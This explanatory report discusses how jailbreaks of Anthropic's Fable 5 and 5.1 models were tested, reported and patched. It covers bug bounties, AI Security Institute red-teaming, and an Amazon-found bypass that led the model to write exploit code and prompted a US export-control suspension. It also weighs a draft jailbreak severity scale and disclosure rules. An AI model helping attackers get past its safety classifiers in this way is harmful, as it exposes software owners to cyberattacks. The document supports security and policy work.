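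Products also change quickly. Within three months of launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had tightened its cybersecurity classifier, loosened its biology safeguards and released a successor with different rules. A newer version isn't always much safer, as xAI's small gains between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 showed. Sally Vincent, an engineer at the security company Exabeam, commented on Fable 5's launch results in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, warning that claims of jailbreak resistance describe a single point in time.

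### Bounties, monitoring, patches and retests

A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling or posting it. The developer's staff reproduce the jailbreak, judge how serious it is, pay the finder and repair the safeguard. For Fable 5, Anthropic set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Paying testers only for successful attacks works badly once success is rare. In a private bounty on Fable 5 before launch, none of the participants' 2,000 submissions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company then began paying people by the hour, partly to keep them interested. Hourly pay also lets the developer know how much effort produced no result.

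Some people publish their claims instead. Shortly after Fable 5's release, someone known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had got around its restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic argued that Pliny had overcome the model's conversational refusals, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company also reviewed recent usage, a sensible check that no outsider could repeat, and found no sign that anyone had got past those classifiers to produce dangerous content.

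Such a review depends on Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5. The company can also search the stored conversations for earlier uses of a newly reported jailbreak. It deletes nearly all of this data after 30 days, so it will usually miss an attacker who used the same jailbreak two months earlier.

The developer has to repeat the tests after a patch or a new model. For Fable 5.1, released on September 1, Anthropic removed two broken tasks from its automated test and added seven new ones. It then ran the revised test eight times on each of four models, including Fable 5, so that the scores were comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model was about as robust as Fable 5.

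Outside testers found a way to get exploits that this comparison couldn't reveal. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got one by combining Fable 5.1's answers to permitted requests with work from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help. If so, these cases add little risk, but a developer that tests its model in isolation wouldn't find them.

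The same system card gives results from three outside companies that tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, but none from the AI Security Institute, which had made quick progress against Fable 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the same model, before release. If outside testers need the developer's invitation, retesting can stop just when a new version makes it necessary.

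### Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, its launch announcement said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. The system card makes this figure less impressive. Participants in the public bounty made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. They attacked the older Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. They couldn't use the API, which ruled out heavy automation, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks.

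The AI Security Institute tested the final safeguards and got further. Within a few hours, its red team had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to complete several steps of an attack, but never reliably a whole one. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Fable 5 went on sale.

Anthropic therefore knew at launch that narrow jailbreaks existed, and reported them in its system card. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It wanted any remaining jailbreak to take enough time and effort that the company would notice it before anyone used it widely.

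Then researchers at Amazon found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with the White House by phone. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

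At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the government barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Simon Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a message every minute, received its last reply just before 10 p.m. (Willison, 2026). According to CNAS, the United States had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

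Anthropic complained that the letter didn't explain the security concern. According to CNAS, officials had heard from a source they considered highly credible that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The officials acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards around it. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, the unprotected model wrote a complete working exploit in 88.4 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. If a small gap in the safeguards gave access to that ability, a very large number of people could use it. Officials had at most a few days to judge whether the gap did give access.

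Anthropic thought the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is strong evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new for the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about how far the technique could go. To learn that, a tester would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic's account gives no such result.

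Most outside experts who spoke up sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that removing this ability would make it worse at protecting software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter said models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

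These opinions deserve less weight than the number of signatures suggests. Moussouris said she wasn't paid, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The experts' views on the harm to defenders deserve more weight, because they could judge it from their own work.

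Politics also affected the dispute. An unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic may have made matters worse by consulting her. Another source suggested that the solution might simply be a change of attitude. The length of the suspension is therefore a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was.

On June 26, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless coding more often. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases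 and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. On July 2, Moussouris complained in the title of a post that "we're still slowing down defenders".

Two months later, Anthropic moved some way towards Moussouris's position. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still blocks such searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Much of the activity that led to the suspension is now allowed.

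### What the tests before launch missed

Amazon's finding was not a universal jailbreak, so it didn't disprove Anthropic's claim at launch that nobody had found one. After Fable 5 returned, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the model had also withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

The episode also does not show that three days of public use achieved more than 1,000 hours of private testing did, because Amazon's researchers may have started testing before June 9. Amazon was a partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos models, and its researchers tested Mythos as well as Fable 5.

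The tests addressed a different question from the one the government asked. Bounty participants succeeded by making the model complete an attack, so they had little reason to report ways to get its help with borderline work that defenders also do. Anthropic had blocked some of that work as a safety margin, so it saw a small breach of the margin as a sign that the design was working. An official who learned only that researchers had bypassed the safeguards could reasonably conclude that they had failed.

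More hours of the same testing probably wouldn't have prevented the crisis. The government had taken part in red teaming Fable 5 in the weeks before launch, but the two sides had not agreed on which kinds of bypass were tolerable. Testing borderline requests as well as plainly criminal ones could have given them concrete cases to argue about before hundreds of millions of people had access.

### A rule for restricting access

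Such an agreement should also settle what happens when someone finds an intolerable bypass. It needs to state what evidence is enough to require action, who reproduces the attack, how long the developer has to respond, what the developer must switch off first, and what would end the restriction. If officials and the developer have to work this out during an emergency, personal relations and commercial pressure will have more influence on the decisions.

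CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing each one and its variants, trying them on other companies' models and assessing the danger. Responses could range from a patch to wider corrections, identity checks or cutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their systems, which protects them even if an attacker uses a different model.

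In June there were almost no options between leaving Fable 5 alone and shutting it down. Export controls restrict people by nationality, but the risk came from one kind of task. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a more precise order could have required it to pass on all security-related requests until testers had finished. People doing unrelated work, such as novelists and accountants, would have kept Fable 5, while defenders would still have had the weaker Opus 4.8.

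CNAS doesn't say which level of danger should trigger which step. Anthropic has made a firm promise only about the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. It says it will begin preliminary countermeasures against these as soon as it confirms their severity. A usable rule also needs thresholds for less severe jailbreaks, which requires a way to rate them.

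### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Soon after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of such a rating, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts | Other available tools can do the same |
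| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level, which is 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however easy or widely known it is.

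Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad score. They can raise it, for example, if nobody can fix the weakness soon or if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program built into much Java software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into countless systems that nobody knew how to protect, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, its output is essentially the same, but the capability gain and severity level are both zero because every scanner now detects the flaw.

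This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, and it explains why the two sides judged the same output so differently in June. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic's evidence indicated, the finding would probably have scored zero for capability gain. The scale would then have classed the jailbreak as informational, even though it led to two models being taken offline. Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing that argument, so the company shouldn't choose the scores alone.

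A moving baseline has the same drawback as estimating only the harm that one developer adds. If five companies' models all share a weakness, every score could be zero even though the total danger was high. The company with the weakest safeguards would in effect set the standard for the others. Assessors could reduce the problem by also publishing the score the jailbreak would get if no comparable model were available.

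Adding the four scores is also questionable. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, although the first might give a single skilled group an extremely dangerous result and the second gives many people a little help. Since the levels are roughly exponential, adding points amounts to multiplying the factors behind them. This would make sense if one point meant the same increase in risk on every axis, but the draft offers no data to show that it does.

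CNAS had suggested four different axes a few days earlier: universality, depth, what the jailbreak unlocks, and diffusion. Depth distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one answer, for a conversation, or for a long task by an agent. That difference mattered in the AI Security Institute's test of Fable 5, where testers found the single-question jailbreak in hours but still had no reliable one for complete tasks after days. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, and it covers only cyber misuse, so it can't rate a jailbreak for biological weapons.

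Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and should stay the same over time, but a jailbreak's level can fall when a competitor releases a stronger model and rise when someone posts the technique online. Each jailbreak rating therefore needs a date and a plan for reviewing it.

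The four axes were unchanged in September, when Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated "high". In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. According to Ferreira, it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the industry seems to be moving toward agreement on what to measure, though not yet on who should do the scoring.

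### Risks to the public, partial patches and disclosure

The most serious objection to relying on tests after release is that customers and strangers bear the risk while the developer learns. A patch can prevent later attacks, but it comes too late to stop the one that revealed the weakness. For ordinary cybercrime, where harm builds up over many attacks, finding and fixing a jailbreak within a day can prevent most of the damage. But if a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even one success is unacceptable. A bounty or a fast patching team therefore doesn't excuse weak test results before launch. If the developer publishes the model's weights, its patches also won't reach the copies people already have.

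A patch may also stop the reported technique without fixing its cause. Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, while Moussouris thought the underlying behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed". Both may be right, since a classifier can learn to recognise one approach while the model keeps the ability behind it. To find out whether the patch works more broadly, testers need to attack the patched system with held-out variations of the technique and publish the success rate alongside the rate for the original.

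The harmless requests blocked by narrow patches also add up to about 5 per cent of coding requests after ten patches, if each patch blocks another 0.5 per cent. Developers can reverse this by retraining the whole classifier or changing the policy. Anthropic did some of both for Fable 5.1, which blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did but still more than Opus 5.

Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it can help attackers. The long-standing practice in computer security is for the finder to tell the company privately and publish the details only after the company has fixed the flaw. Moussouris helped write this practice into international standards. It works less well for jailbreaks. The same technique may work on several companies' models, so publishing it after one company's patch exposes the others. Some weaknesses may also have no complete fix, so waiting for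 one would mean never publishing.

CNAS's process would address the shared weaknesses by testing each jailbreak on other models before the government authorised disclosure. But requiring authorisation would give officials power over research that might embarrass them or a favoured company. A fixed deadline, after which researchers could publish at least a general account, would limit that power.

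One drawback of secrecy is that a company can keep a jailbreak's official severity lower by keeping the technique private, because Anthropic's scale gives no points for discoverability to a jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter. A reasonable compromise is to publish the affected models, the date, the score on each axis and the retest results, but withhold the prompts. Other developers and a few independent testers would receive the full report so they could check the company's score against the evidence. Almost none of the experts who took sides in June had been able to do this.
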